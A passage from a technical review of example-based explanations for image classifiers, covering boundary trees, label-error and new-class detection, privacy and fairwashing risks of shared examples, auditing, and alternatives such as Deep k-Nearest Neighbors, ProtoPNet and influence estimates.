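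Someone with the training set can make a longer list without a tree. For 2 and 7, they would take the images that the network considers most likely to be one of these two digits, with the other as its second choice, and match each image with the nearest one from the other class. Even comparing every 2 with every 7 means calculating only about 36 million distances between lists of ten numbers, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

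### Label errors

In the projection between 3 and 5, Wu and colleagues noticed three digits that seemed mislabelled. Two looked like 9s, but one was labelled 3 and the other 5. The third apparently looked like a 3 but was labelled 5, though their description of it contradicts itself. They report that a later investigation confirmed the errors, and refer to a blog post about problem digits in MNIST.

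They argue that a mislabelled example still resembles its true class, so it lies near the boundary. This depends on how far the network has learned the wrong label. The table shows three possible outputs for a 9 mislabelled as a 3.

| Probability of 3 | Probability of 9 | Tree labelled with the network's predictions | Tree labelled with the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | probably discarded as an ordinary 9 | probably stored |
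| 0.50 | 0.48 | probably stored | probably stored |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | probably discarded as an ordinary 3 | probably discarded as an ordinary 3 |

The last row is the most worrying. A network trained until it makes no mistakes on the training set has learned to reproduce every wrong label, and the tree will miss the errors that the network has learned most thoroughly.

The usual way to find label errors avoids this by judging each example with a network that has not seen its label. The builder splits the training set into, say, five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts. Each network classifies the part it did not see, and a person checks the examples whose given label received the lowest probability. A well-known version, confident learning, sets a separate threshold for each class because a network may be less sure of some classes than others. The method requires five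 rounds of training, but it covers all 60,000 images, whereas the EB-tree shows 102.

Wu and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels the tree missed, or how many correctly labelled digits looked just as suspicious. To find out, a researcher could change 600 labels at random, retrain the network and count how many each method finds. A tree that stays at about 100 nodes could find at most a sixth of them. The tree's main advantage is that it places a suspicious digit next to a similar one from another class, which helps the person checking it. Showing each example on the ranked list with its nearest neighbours would give the same benefit.

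### New classes

A classifier has to choose one of the classes it knows, so a network trained on the digits 0 to 8 will give a 9 some other label, often with high confidence. To detect such cases, Wu and colleagues compare a new image only with the training images that end at the same final node of the tree, and so followed the same path to it.

The method has three steps:

1. For the new image and for each training image that ends at the node, calculate the probabilities of choosing the node, its parent or one of its children, much as Zoran and colleagues did when they trained a network through the tree.
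2. Give each image a strangeness score, α, which measures how far its probabilities differ from those of the other training images at the node.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of those training images that are at least as strange as the new one:

p = #(training images at the node with α at least as high as the new image's) / #(training images at the node)

A low p-value suggests a new class. In one example, a 9 that the network confidently classified as a 4 had a p-value of 0.0069, so only about 7 in every 1,000 training images at that node were as strange.

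For the full test, they trained LeNet-5 on the digits 0 to 8, built a tree with 52 nodes and mixed nines into a stream of test images. With a threshold of 0.01, the method detected 991 of 1,000 nines, or 99.1 per cent. An existing method that also uses p-values scored 99.2 per cent, but the tree needed about 97.1 per cent less computation.

The 99.1 per cent that Wu and colleagues call accuracy is only the detection rate. They do not report how many other digits the method wrongly flagged, and a detector that flagged every image would have detected all 1,000 nines. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, a stream of 1,000 nines and 9,000 other digits would produce 90 false alarms, and 92 per cent of the flagged images would be nines. If only one image in 1,000 were a nine, that share would fall to about 9 per cent.

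There are two reasons to expect a rate above 1 per cent. The first is that some nodes may have very few training images. Suppose a node has m training images, and the strangeness of a new image from a known class follows the same distribution as theirs. The number of training images at least as strange as the new one is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to m. With m = 20, the p-value falls below 0.01 only if that number is 0, which happens 4.8 per cent of the time. Counting the new image among the images at the node prevents these false alarms, because the p-value can then never be below 1/21. But the method would also miss every new-class image that ends at that node.

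The second reason is that the network learned from the comparison images, and networks tend to be more confident about training images than about new ones. Suppose 99 per cent of the training 4s get a top probability above 0.999. A 9 that gets 0.99 will stand out, but so will an ordinary new 4 with the same probability. Comparing new images with known digits kept out of training would make the p-values more reliable. Testing the network's top probability alone would also be useful, since the tree may add little to it.

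The saving in computation has limited value for a network this small. Comparing an image's softmax output with those of all 54,000 or so training images of the nine known digits takes about half a million squared differences, which is very little work for a modern processor. The saving would be more useful with a far larger training set. The experiment also left out only one digit, and a fuller test would leave out each of the ten in turn.

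The main difficulty for model sharing is that the comparison uses all the training images that end at a node, not just the one stored there, so a user who receives only the tree's 52 images cannot calculate a p-value. The provider could instead publish each node's average probabilities and a cut-off for how far a new image may differ from them. Users could then run a similar check without seeing more training images.

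### What a shared tree discloses

*Sharing Deep Neural Network Models with Interpretation* considers the case where one party develops a network and another uses it. The user wants to know whether to trust the network, but privacy rules or company policy may prevent the developer from releasing the training data. The EB-tree is a compromise that reveals only 0.17 per cent of the training images for MNIST and 0.24 per cent for CIFAR-10.

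These percentages are low, but each disclosed record is disclosed in full. This hardly matters for handwritten digits, but publishing a medical scan reveals both what it contains and that the patient was in the training set. Attackers usually have to infer whether a record was in the training set, and they can be wrong. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) point out in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that explanations consisting of training examples let them know for certain.

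They tested explanations that show the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. An attacker who already has someone's record can submit it and check whether the explanation includes it. The table shows how often this happened when each explanation contained five examples.

| Training set | Group | Share of training set (%) | Records revealed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish photographs | everything | 100 | 24 |
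| Dog and fish photographs | pictures with birds | 0.6 | 84 |
| Hospital patients | everyone | 100 | 63 |
| Hospital patients | under 10 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Census records | everyone | 100 | 21 |
| Census records | Asian and Pacific Islander | 3 | 40 |
| Census records | Black | 10 | 16 |
| Census records | under 20 | 5 | 1 |

Small groups were often much more exposed, although some were tiny, such as the four children who made up 0.2 per cent of the 2,000 hospital records. The last two rows are exceptions. Shokri and colleagues explain that age strongly predicts the outcome in the census data, since only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 had a high income. Their records were therefore easy to classify and had little influence on the model. Exposure seems to depend on how unusual a record is for the model as well as on the size of its group.

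A boundary tree chooses its examples differently, so these rates do not apply to it. But it also leaves out people whom the network classifies easily and keeps the unusual cases near the boundary. Suppose a hospital trains a network on 100,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a rare condition, and its tree stores 200 patients, 20 of whom have the condition. The risk of disclosure is then 2 per cent for patients with the condition and 0.18 per cent for everyone else. A provider should report the rate for each group, because the overall rate of 0.2 per cent does not show this difference.

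A tree does have one clear privacy advantage in that it can never reveal more than its stored examples, however many queries a user sends. Influence-based explanations can keep revealing new training examples. In *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, an earlier version of the same study, Shokri, Strobel and Zick mapped which of 1,800 dog and fish photographs served as explanations for which others. One photograph was among the five explanations for 407 others, while 1,154 never appeared as explanations. An attacker could still collect the remaining 646, or 36 per cent of the training set.

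The provider can also choose whose records to publish. Wu and colleagues suggest considering the privacy of individual records during selection, though they did not test this. A hospital could build the tree only from consenting patients' records and then measure its fidelity to the network. The loss of fidelity might be small, because many different sets of examples can copy a network closely in softmax space.

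### Choosing flattering examples

The same freedom lets a provider choose examples that make the network look good. Suppose a bank's network gives two loan applicants the same output, 0.30 for approval and 0.70 for refusal. One has large debts, while the other has good finances but lives in a poor district. The tree uses only distances between outputs, so the bank can replace the second applicant with the first without changing any path, prediction or fidelity score. Users would then see the network refuse an applicant with large debts instead of one with good finances from a poor district.

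Exact matches are rare, but substituting a close match would change few predictions. If each of 102 nodes had just one acceptable substitute, the provider could choose among 2¹⁰² (about 5 × 10³⁰) versions of the tree.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this kind of deception in *Fairwashing*. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values, and showed how to do it with a surrogate that is fairer than the model it imitates. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how much fidelity such a surrogate loses. They trained models on four datasets and fitted simple linear surrogates that had to be less than half as unfair as the original models. One measure of unfairness was the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

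| Dataset | Unfairness of the original models | Fidelity of the fairer surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.06 to 0.17 | over 92 |
| Bank marketing | 0.04 to 0.13 | over 96 |
| Reoffending | 0.14 to 0.31 | over 81 |
| Credit default | 0.01 to 0.04 | over 90 |

The credit result means little, because those models were already nearly fair. The reoffending models were the most unfair, and their surrogates had the lowest minimum fidelity. On the other datasets, a user who looked only at fidelity would have had little reason to be suspicious. The surrogates did about as well on people whose data was not used to build them, so testing fidelity on new data would not usually expose the deception. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among surrogates with similarly high fidelity. The wider this range, the more a provider can mislead users about a model's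 fairness.

These surrogates look fair because they give some people different answers from the original model, which leaves traces an auditor can look for. A surrogate's fidelity differs more between groups when someone has deliberately made it look fairer, so *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, 2022) compares fidelity across groups. The bank's tree would pass this test, because swapping the two applicants leaves fidelity unchanged in every group.

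### Checking the provider's tree

An auditor could instead check whether the published examples are typical of the training set. This is unreliable even for ordinary samples. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed how to pick records that make an unfair system look fair and still resemble a random sample. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, consider a stronger check, in which an authority with access to the full dataset tests whether the sample represents it. This check is unsuitable for boundary trees, because an EB-tree favours examples near the boundary by design and would fail even if it were published honestly.

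The authority should instead rebuild the tree from the full dataset and compare the result with the published one. This works only if the provider fixes the selection rule in advance, including the random numbers used in the neighbour search. Otherwise the provider could try thousands of random settings and publish the tree that makes its model look best.

If the data must stay secret even from the authority, cryptography may help. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a commitment to bind the provider to one model and a zero-knowledge proof to show that the provider followed the agreed explanation method, both without revealing the model. The provider and the customer each contribute a random number, so neither controls the random choices. Creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes for neural networks with the standard method, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. *ExpProof* is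 designed for LIME's local linear models. A version for boundary trees would have to prove that the provider had correctly processed the entire training set, which would probably take much longer but would only be needed once per tree.

Such a proof would show that the provider built the tree correctly from a particular dataset, but the provider may have prepared that dataset to pass the audit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on manipulated data so that it was over 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind. They judged six of nine published certification schemes to be at least partly vulnerable to such attacks. They propose auditing with data that the provider could not have seen while preparing the model.

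If the service returns full probabilities, users can build a boundary tree themselves by submitting a few thousand of their own images and labelling each with the network's prediction. The provider then discloses no training records and does not choose which images appear in the tree. Such a tree cannot reveal wrong labels or gaps in the training data, but it shows where the network's class boundaries lie among the kinds of images the user has.

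## Choosing between a boundary tree and other example-based explanations

A boundary tree is one way to explain a network's answer with training examples. Other methods search the whole training set, build the comparison into the network, or compare parts of images instead of whole images. The best choice depends on what the user wants to know and whether the builder can retrain the network.

### From a tree to a graph

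In 2020, Wu and colleagues published SMINT (Shared Model INTerpreter), a successor to the EB-tree. It replaces the tree with a boundary graph, which also organises training examples to mimic the network's predictions. SMINT adds saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, and a test that uses the network's hidden layers to measure how reliable an explanation is. Wu and colleagues report that SMINT achieved fidelity above 99 per cent on both MNIST and ImageNet while disclosing a tiny fraction of the training data, and that it did better than existing methods in a pilot study with people.

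A graph can avoid some search errors because a node can have edges to several others. In the tree of four points, an extra edge between (0,3) and (3,4) would let the search for the query at (2,4) take one more step to the nearest example and predict A.

The ImageNet result is more informative than the MNIST one, because networks make many more errors on ImageNet. The ResNet50 that Wu, Efros and Yu trained with an ordinary softmax layer was wrong on 24 per cent of the images, so a surrogate that agreed with such a network on 99 per cent of them would have to reproduce at least 23 of every 24 errors. A test of a boundary graph in softmax space should still include a simple baseline of one confident example per class, which would use about a thousandth of the training set.

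### Searching the whole training set

Researchers were combining neural networks with nearest-neighbour search long before boundary trees. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a South Korean group that began using trained networks to weight the features in these searches around 1999. Some of its schemes used the same weights for every query, while others adjusted them for each one.

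Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search at every layer of a trained network, without retraining it:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training examples closest to the query.
2. For each class, count how many of these neighbours, across all layers, belong to other classes.
3. Make the same count for a set of calibration images kept out of training, using their true labels. The p-value for a class is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as the query's.
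4. Predict the class with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has three layers, and 200 of a query's 225 neighbours are 4s and 25 are 9s. The number of neighbours from other classes is 25 for class 4 and 200 for class 9. If only 60 of 750 calibration images have 25 or more neighbours from other classes, the credibility of the answer "4" is 8 per cent. This is low even though eight in nine neighbours are 4s, because most ordinary digits have fewer than 25 neighbours from other classes.

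The method was about as accurate as the network alone, at 99.1 per cent against 99.2 on MNIST, 90.9 against 90.6 on photographs of house numbers, and 93.6 against 93.4 on traffic signs. These figures do not establish fidelity, meaning that the method's predictions match the network's, because the two could make their errors on different images. On the house numbers, they could disagree on as many as 18.5 per cent of images.

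Credibility is most useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the MNIST system pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6 per cent, while the network's average softmax confidence was 33 per cent. Using calibration images to compute credibility also avoids one cause of the false alarms that affect the EB-tree's test for new classes. However, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) found in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that credibility did not reliably flag images altered to fool the system.

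Papernot and McDaniel also found wrong labels in the MNIST test set by looking for images where the method disagreed with the dataset's label and had high credibility. Some of these images were ambiguous rather than mislabelled. The network had not trained on the test images, so it could not have learned their wrong labels. The main weakness of looking for label errors in an EB-tree is that the network may have learned the wrong labels during training.

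One of their examples shows how neighbours can suggest an experiment. A network predicted "basketball" for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The photograph's ten nearest training images from that class showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air, so the researchers suspected that the football mattered. When they cropped it out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images from the new class showed tennis players in white on green lawns. Cropping also changed the picture's framing, so painting over the ball would be a cleaner test.

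Searching every layer produces far more neighbours than anyone can look at. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, search only one layer. Their method, EBE-DNN, finds the k training examples closest to the query and gives each a weight of 1/k. If seven of ten neighbours are cats, "cat" scores 0.7. The method predicts the class with the most neighbours, so the user can see exactly which examples determined the prediction.

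Dong and colleagues searched for neighbours using each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a common image classifier. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to the network's at layers 16 and 19 but fell sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the best layers were in the middle, and some were more accurate than the network. The number of neighbours mattered much less, and ten worked well. A builder should therefore test several layers before choosing one, and measure fidelity as well as accuracy.

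With equal weights, the tenth neighbour counts as much as the first, however far away it is. *GraphNNK* (2026), which classifies graphs (networks of connected points), instead weights the neighbours so that their combination best reproduces the query's representation. A neighbour that adds nothing new gets a weight of zero, so the user sees fewer near-duplicates.

A single nearest neighbour is often a poor surrogate for the network, even when the search covers the whole training set. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) reports how often the neighbour's label matched the network's prediction on 1,000 test images. Agreement rose from 96.2 per cent at the first layer tested to 99.8 per cent at the last on MNIST, and from 32.8 to 88.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. Because it used the softmax output, the EB-tree reached 99.56 per cent on CIFAR-10 with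 only 119 examples, though for a different network. But the full search can choose from 50,000 images, so it is much more likely to find one that resembles the query.

### Building the comparison into the network

All these methods add the search after training. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) instead makes it part of the network. Its model, NN-kNN, converts the query and a sample of stored training examples into representations and measures the weighted distance between the query and each example. Each example has its own learned radius and becomes active when the query falls inside it. Active examples add to the scores of their classes, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

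The weights can differ between stored examples, which gives the similarity measure the flexibility that Hüllermeier asked for. One test used artificial data with two features, x and y, in which only x mattered when x was below 100 and only y mattered otherwise. NN-kNN was 71.8 per cent accurate with one set of weights for all examples, and 93.2 per cent accurate when each example could have its own combination of four sets. An ordinary network was 67.3 per cent accurate.

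The results on images depend on how the builder trains the model.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | House numbers accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.9 | 87.5 |
| NN-kNN trained with the network, 500 examples | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| NN-kNN trained with the network, 2,000 examples | 67.5 | 84.1 |
| NN-kNN on a frozen, already trained network | 58.5 | 75.0 |
| Plain nearest neighbours on the same frozen network | 64.7 | 86.9 |

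NN-kNN is almost as accurate as an ordinary classifier when it is trained together with the network. But that classifier is weak, with an error rate of 31 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.10 per cent for the network behind the EB-tree, and it is not clear that NN-kNN would come as close to a better one. On a frozen network, NN-kNN does worse than a plain neighbour search, which Ye, Leake and colleagues attribute to overfitting and to comparing each query with only 500 examples. It is therefore a poor choice for explaining an image classifier already in use.

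The examples that NN-kNN displays contribute directly to its prediction, as they do in a tree built on a network trained with a boundary set, but they may not make sense to a user. For the film review "I loved looking at this movie", the most active example was "I loved this film", but the second most active was a negative review. Ye, Leake and colleagues leave a formal test of interpretability to future work.

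### Typical examples and parts of pictures

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide case-based reasoning methods into nearest-neighbour methods and prototype methods. A prototype usually stands for many similar examples. A boundary tree shares features with both, since it searches for a close example but only within a small fixed set.

The simplest prototype methods select whole training examples. Dong and colleagues describe one that selects prototypes, which represent the data well, and criticisms, which the prototypes represent badly. If a collection had 95 plain 7s and five with a crossbar, a plain 7 would be a prototype and a crossed 7 would be a criticism. A user can then tell which pictures are typical and which are unusual, whereas a boundary tree includes both without distinguishing them. But the selection summarises the data and, as Dong and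 colleagues point out, does not directly explain individual predictions.

Prototype networks make predictions by comparing an input with prototypes. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the network measures the distance from a whole input to each prototype in the representation of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. The later ProtoPNet compares parts of images. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) offers ProtoPNet as an alternative to explaining an opaque network after training. In Rudin's example, the network seems to compare a bird's head, throat and feathers with those of a clay-coloured sparrow. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from.

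Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, explain the steps. The first layers turn an image into a grid of vectors, each describing one region. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between each region and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity score:

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a very small number. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, while 0.01 gives about 4.6, so only close matches score highly. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest score anywhere in the image. The last layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each class. During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the closest region from a training image of the same class, which gives the user a real picture to look at.

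ProtoTree puts a decision tree in place of the last layer. Its diagram resembles a boundary tree, but the two work differently.

| | Boundary tree | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a node | A whole training example and its label | A small patch of a training image |
| Rule for moving | Go to the child if it is closer to the query than the node and the other children | Take one branch if the query contains something like the patch, and the other if it does not |
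| Source of the answer | The label of the final node | The classes stored at the end of the branch |
| Training | Works on an existing network | Trains the network and the tree together |

A ProtoTree path can therefore read as a list of reasons, such as "has a red throat, has no striped wing". Each step helps decide the answer, whereas the early examples on a boundary tree's path often don't affect it. However, the user still has to guess what the network matched in each ProtoTree patch, and Kim and colleagues' study suggests that people often guess wrong.

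Some designs fall between the two. PivotTree, which *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) mentions in its review of the field, builds its tree on whole inputs, so it can handle tables and time series as well as images. *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules* (Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski, 2025) starts from pairs of prototypes of opposite classes, much like the edges of a boundary tree. Each pair marks out a region of the data, and a small decision tree fitted to that region gives rules that use named features.

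On electricity price data, Blachnik and colleagues' method was 83.7 per cent accurate using 25 small decision trees, one per region, with about 26 rules each. A single decision tree needed 550 rules to reach 83.8 per cent. The small trees contained more rules altogether, about 655, but a user with one case needs to read only one tree. Blachnik and colleagues tested the method only on tabular data with two classes. They trained the trees to predict the true labels, but a builder could train them on a network's predictions instead. The rules would then show which differences between two examples matter, which a pair of photographs cannot do.

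### Similar to a network and similar to a person

All these explanations rely on the user seeing the same resemblance that the network computed. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a network can compute a high similarity between images that look different to people, and the reverse.

The first experiment used a bird photograph in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a head prototype to the bird's head. After noise too faint for people to notice was added, the network matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still named the right species. So the network can score two regions as similar even when they don't look alike to a person.

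In the second, they compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, as might happen if pictures came from different sources. They then gave the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test images. The two versions looked almost identical, but the uncompressed ones got much lower similarity scores. The network had learned to use the traces of compression, and its explanations did not show this.

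The second experiment raises the more serious concern about boundary trees. If a hospital's scans of one disease mostly came from one scanner, the tree could show a convincing match between two scans even though the network was responding to the scanner. A builder can check for this by saving the test images at a different quality, or changing their brightness slightly, and counting how often the final node changes.

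Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes in a prototype network that classifies birds with the closest matches from photographs of cars, and the network still recognised bird species with 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy therefore cannot show that the pictures in an explanation mean what they appear to mean, and neither can fidelity in softmax space.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust, though less accurate. A later network, PIP-Net, learns its prototypes by comparing altered copies of the same image, which makes it less likely to treat regions that look different to people as similar. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents a method that lets users help split a prototype that seems to mix several visual ideas. On artificial pictures of birds, the method split one such prototype into one for a red wing with a leg and another for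 a leg alone.

Some of the mismatch may be unavoidable with a fixed distance. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites evidence from the 1970s that people's judgements of similarity depend on context and on the direction of the comparison. Straight-line distance is the same in both directions and ignores context. Later work in psychology found that distance can match human judgement very well if the feature weights change with the context.

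Researchers have recently begun to measure visual resemblance directly. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses two automatic scores designed to approximate human judgement, and reports an average improvement of 17 per cent over the best earlier method on five datasets. *ProDG* (2026), which generates its prototypes instead of taking them from training data, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how closely the prototypes resembled the input. These tests measure plausibility. A search that ignored the network and looked for similar pictures could score well on both, so they need to be paired with a check such as Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test.

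In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) try to keep the link between the pictures and the prediction without retraining the main network. That network is DINOv2, a large vision network trained on unlabelled images. Their method learns 1,024 visual parts, such as wheels, and describes each image with at most 16 of them. Every location in the image belongs to exactly one part, and a second code records the part's appearance, such as the type of wheel. A small network then rebuilds DINOv2's summary of the image from this description alone.

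A simple classifier using the rebuilt summary was 83.2 per cent accurate on ImageNet, and one using the original was 83.4 per cent accurate. The parts were also more consistent from image to image than those of methods that rely on language. Everything the first classifier receives passes through the parts, so they determine its answer. But it is a stand-in for a classifier that uses DINOv2 directly, and the similar accuracies do not show how often the two give the same answer.

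### Similarity and influence

A training example can be the nearest neighbour of an input without having much influence on the network's answer, so a user who sees it may wrongly assume that the network learned the answer from it. Similarity is measured between the trained network's representations of the two inputs, whereas influence is how much the answer would change if the training data had been different. If a training set contains 50 almost identical pictures of a red car, any of them could be the nearest neighbour of a new red car. Removing that picture before training would change very little, because the network would learn the same thing from the other 49.

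Removing an example from a boundary tree can change the tree's predictions but leaves the network unchanged. In the earlier two-class example, the sorted tree stored the examples to which the network gave class 1 probabilities of 0.58 and 0.40. Without the first of these, the tree would store the example at 0.70 instead, and its prediction would change at 0.55 rather than 0.49. The network's prediction would still change at 0.50. Only retraining the network without the removed example could show whether the network's predictions depend on it.

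Yadav and Chaudhuri did this kind of retraining for 500 test images. For each image, they removed its nearest neighbours from the training set, trained a new network from scratch and checked whether the prediction for that image had changed.

| Neighbours removed | Predictions changed, MNIST (%) | Predictions changed, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 23.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 22.8 |
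| 15 | 0.6 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 19.5 |

On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the predictions changed after a single image was removed and the network retrained, but retraining alone probably caused most of the changes, since two networks often disagree even when their training data are identical. Removing 20 images had no greater effect, and the average loss on the test images fell, whereas it should have risen if the neighbours had supported the right answers. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report retraining on the full data as a control, so their results cannot separate the effect of removing images from that of retraining.

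They also removed the examples that influence functions ranked highest. The predictions changed for none of the MNIST images and 19 to 23 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, much as before. This does not show that the two methods are equally good, because the calculation took so much computation that the search for influential examples was limited to 1,000 training images. Someone who wants to know which data caused a decision should use an estimate of influence to choose candidates, then retrain several networks with and without them.

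### Matching the method to the purpose

No one appears to have published a study of a boundary tree built on a current large language model or vision model. Language models would be especially difficult because they choose between tens of thousands of words and word fragments at each step, and storing even one example for each would make a very large tree. A builder could instead grow a two-class tree on the model's representations for a narrower question, such as whether the model answers yes or no. Developers rarely release the training data of such models, so the builder would usually have to supply the stored examples.

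For image classifiers and other models with a modest number of classes, the choice depends mainly on the purpose.

| Purpose | Suitable method | Examples involved | Change to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show contrasting cases while disclosing little training data | Boundary tree | A short path through about 100 stored examples | None |
| Find the training pictures most like a query | Neighbour search at a hidden layer, as in EBE-DNN | About 10, from the whole training set | None |
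| Detect unfamiliar inputs | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 75 at each layer, plus a calibration set | None |
| Make the prediction from the displayed examples | NN-kNN, or a tree on a network trained with a boundary set | The active examples among 500, or a path through about 30 | Retraining |
| Point to parts of a picture | ProtoPNet or ProtoTree | Patches of training images | Retraining |
| Point to parts without changing a large vision network | DisParQ | Up to 16 parts per image | None, but needs extra trained layers |
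| Summarise a dataset | Prototypes and criticisms | As many as the builder chooses | None |
| Find the training data behind a decision | Influence estimates, followed by retraining | A few candidates | Several retrained copies |
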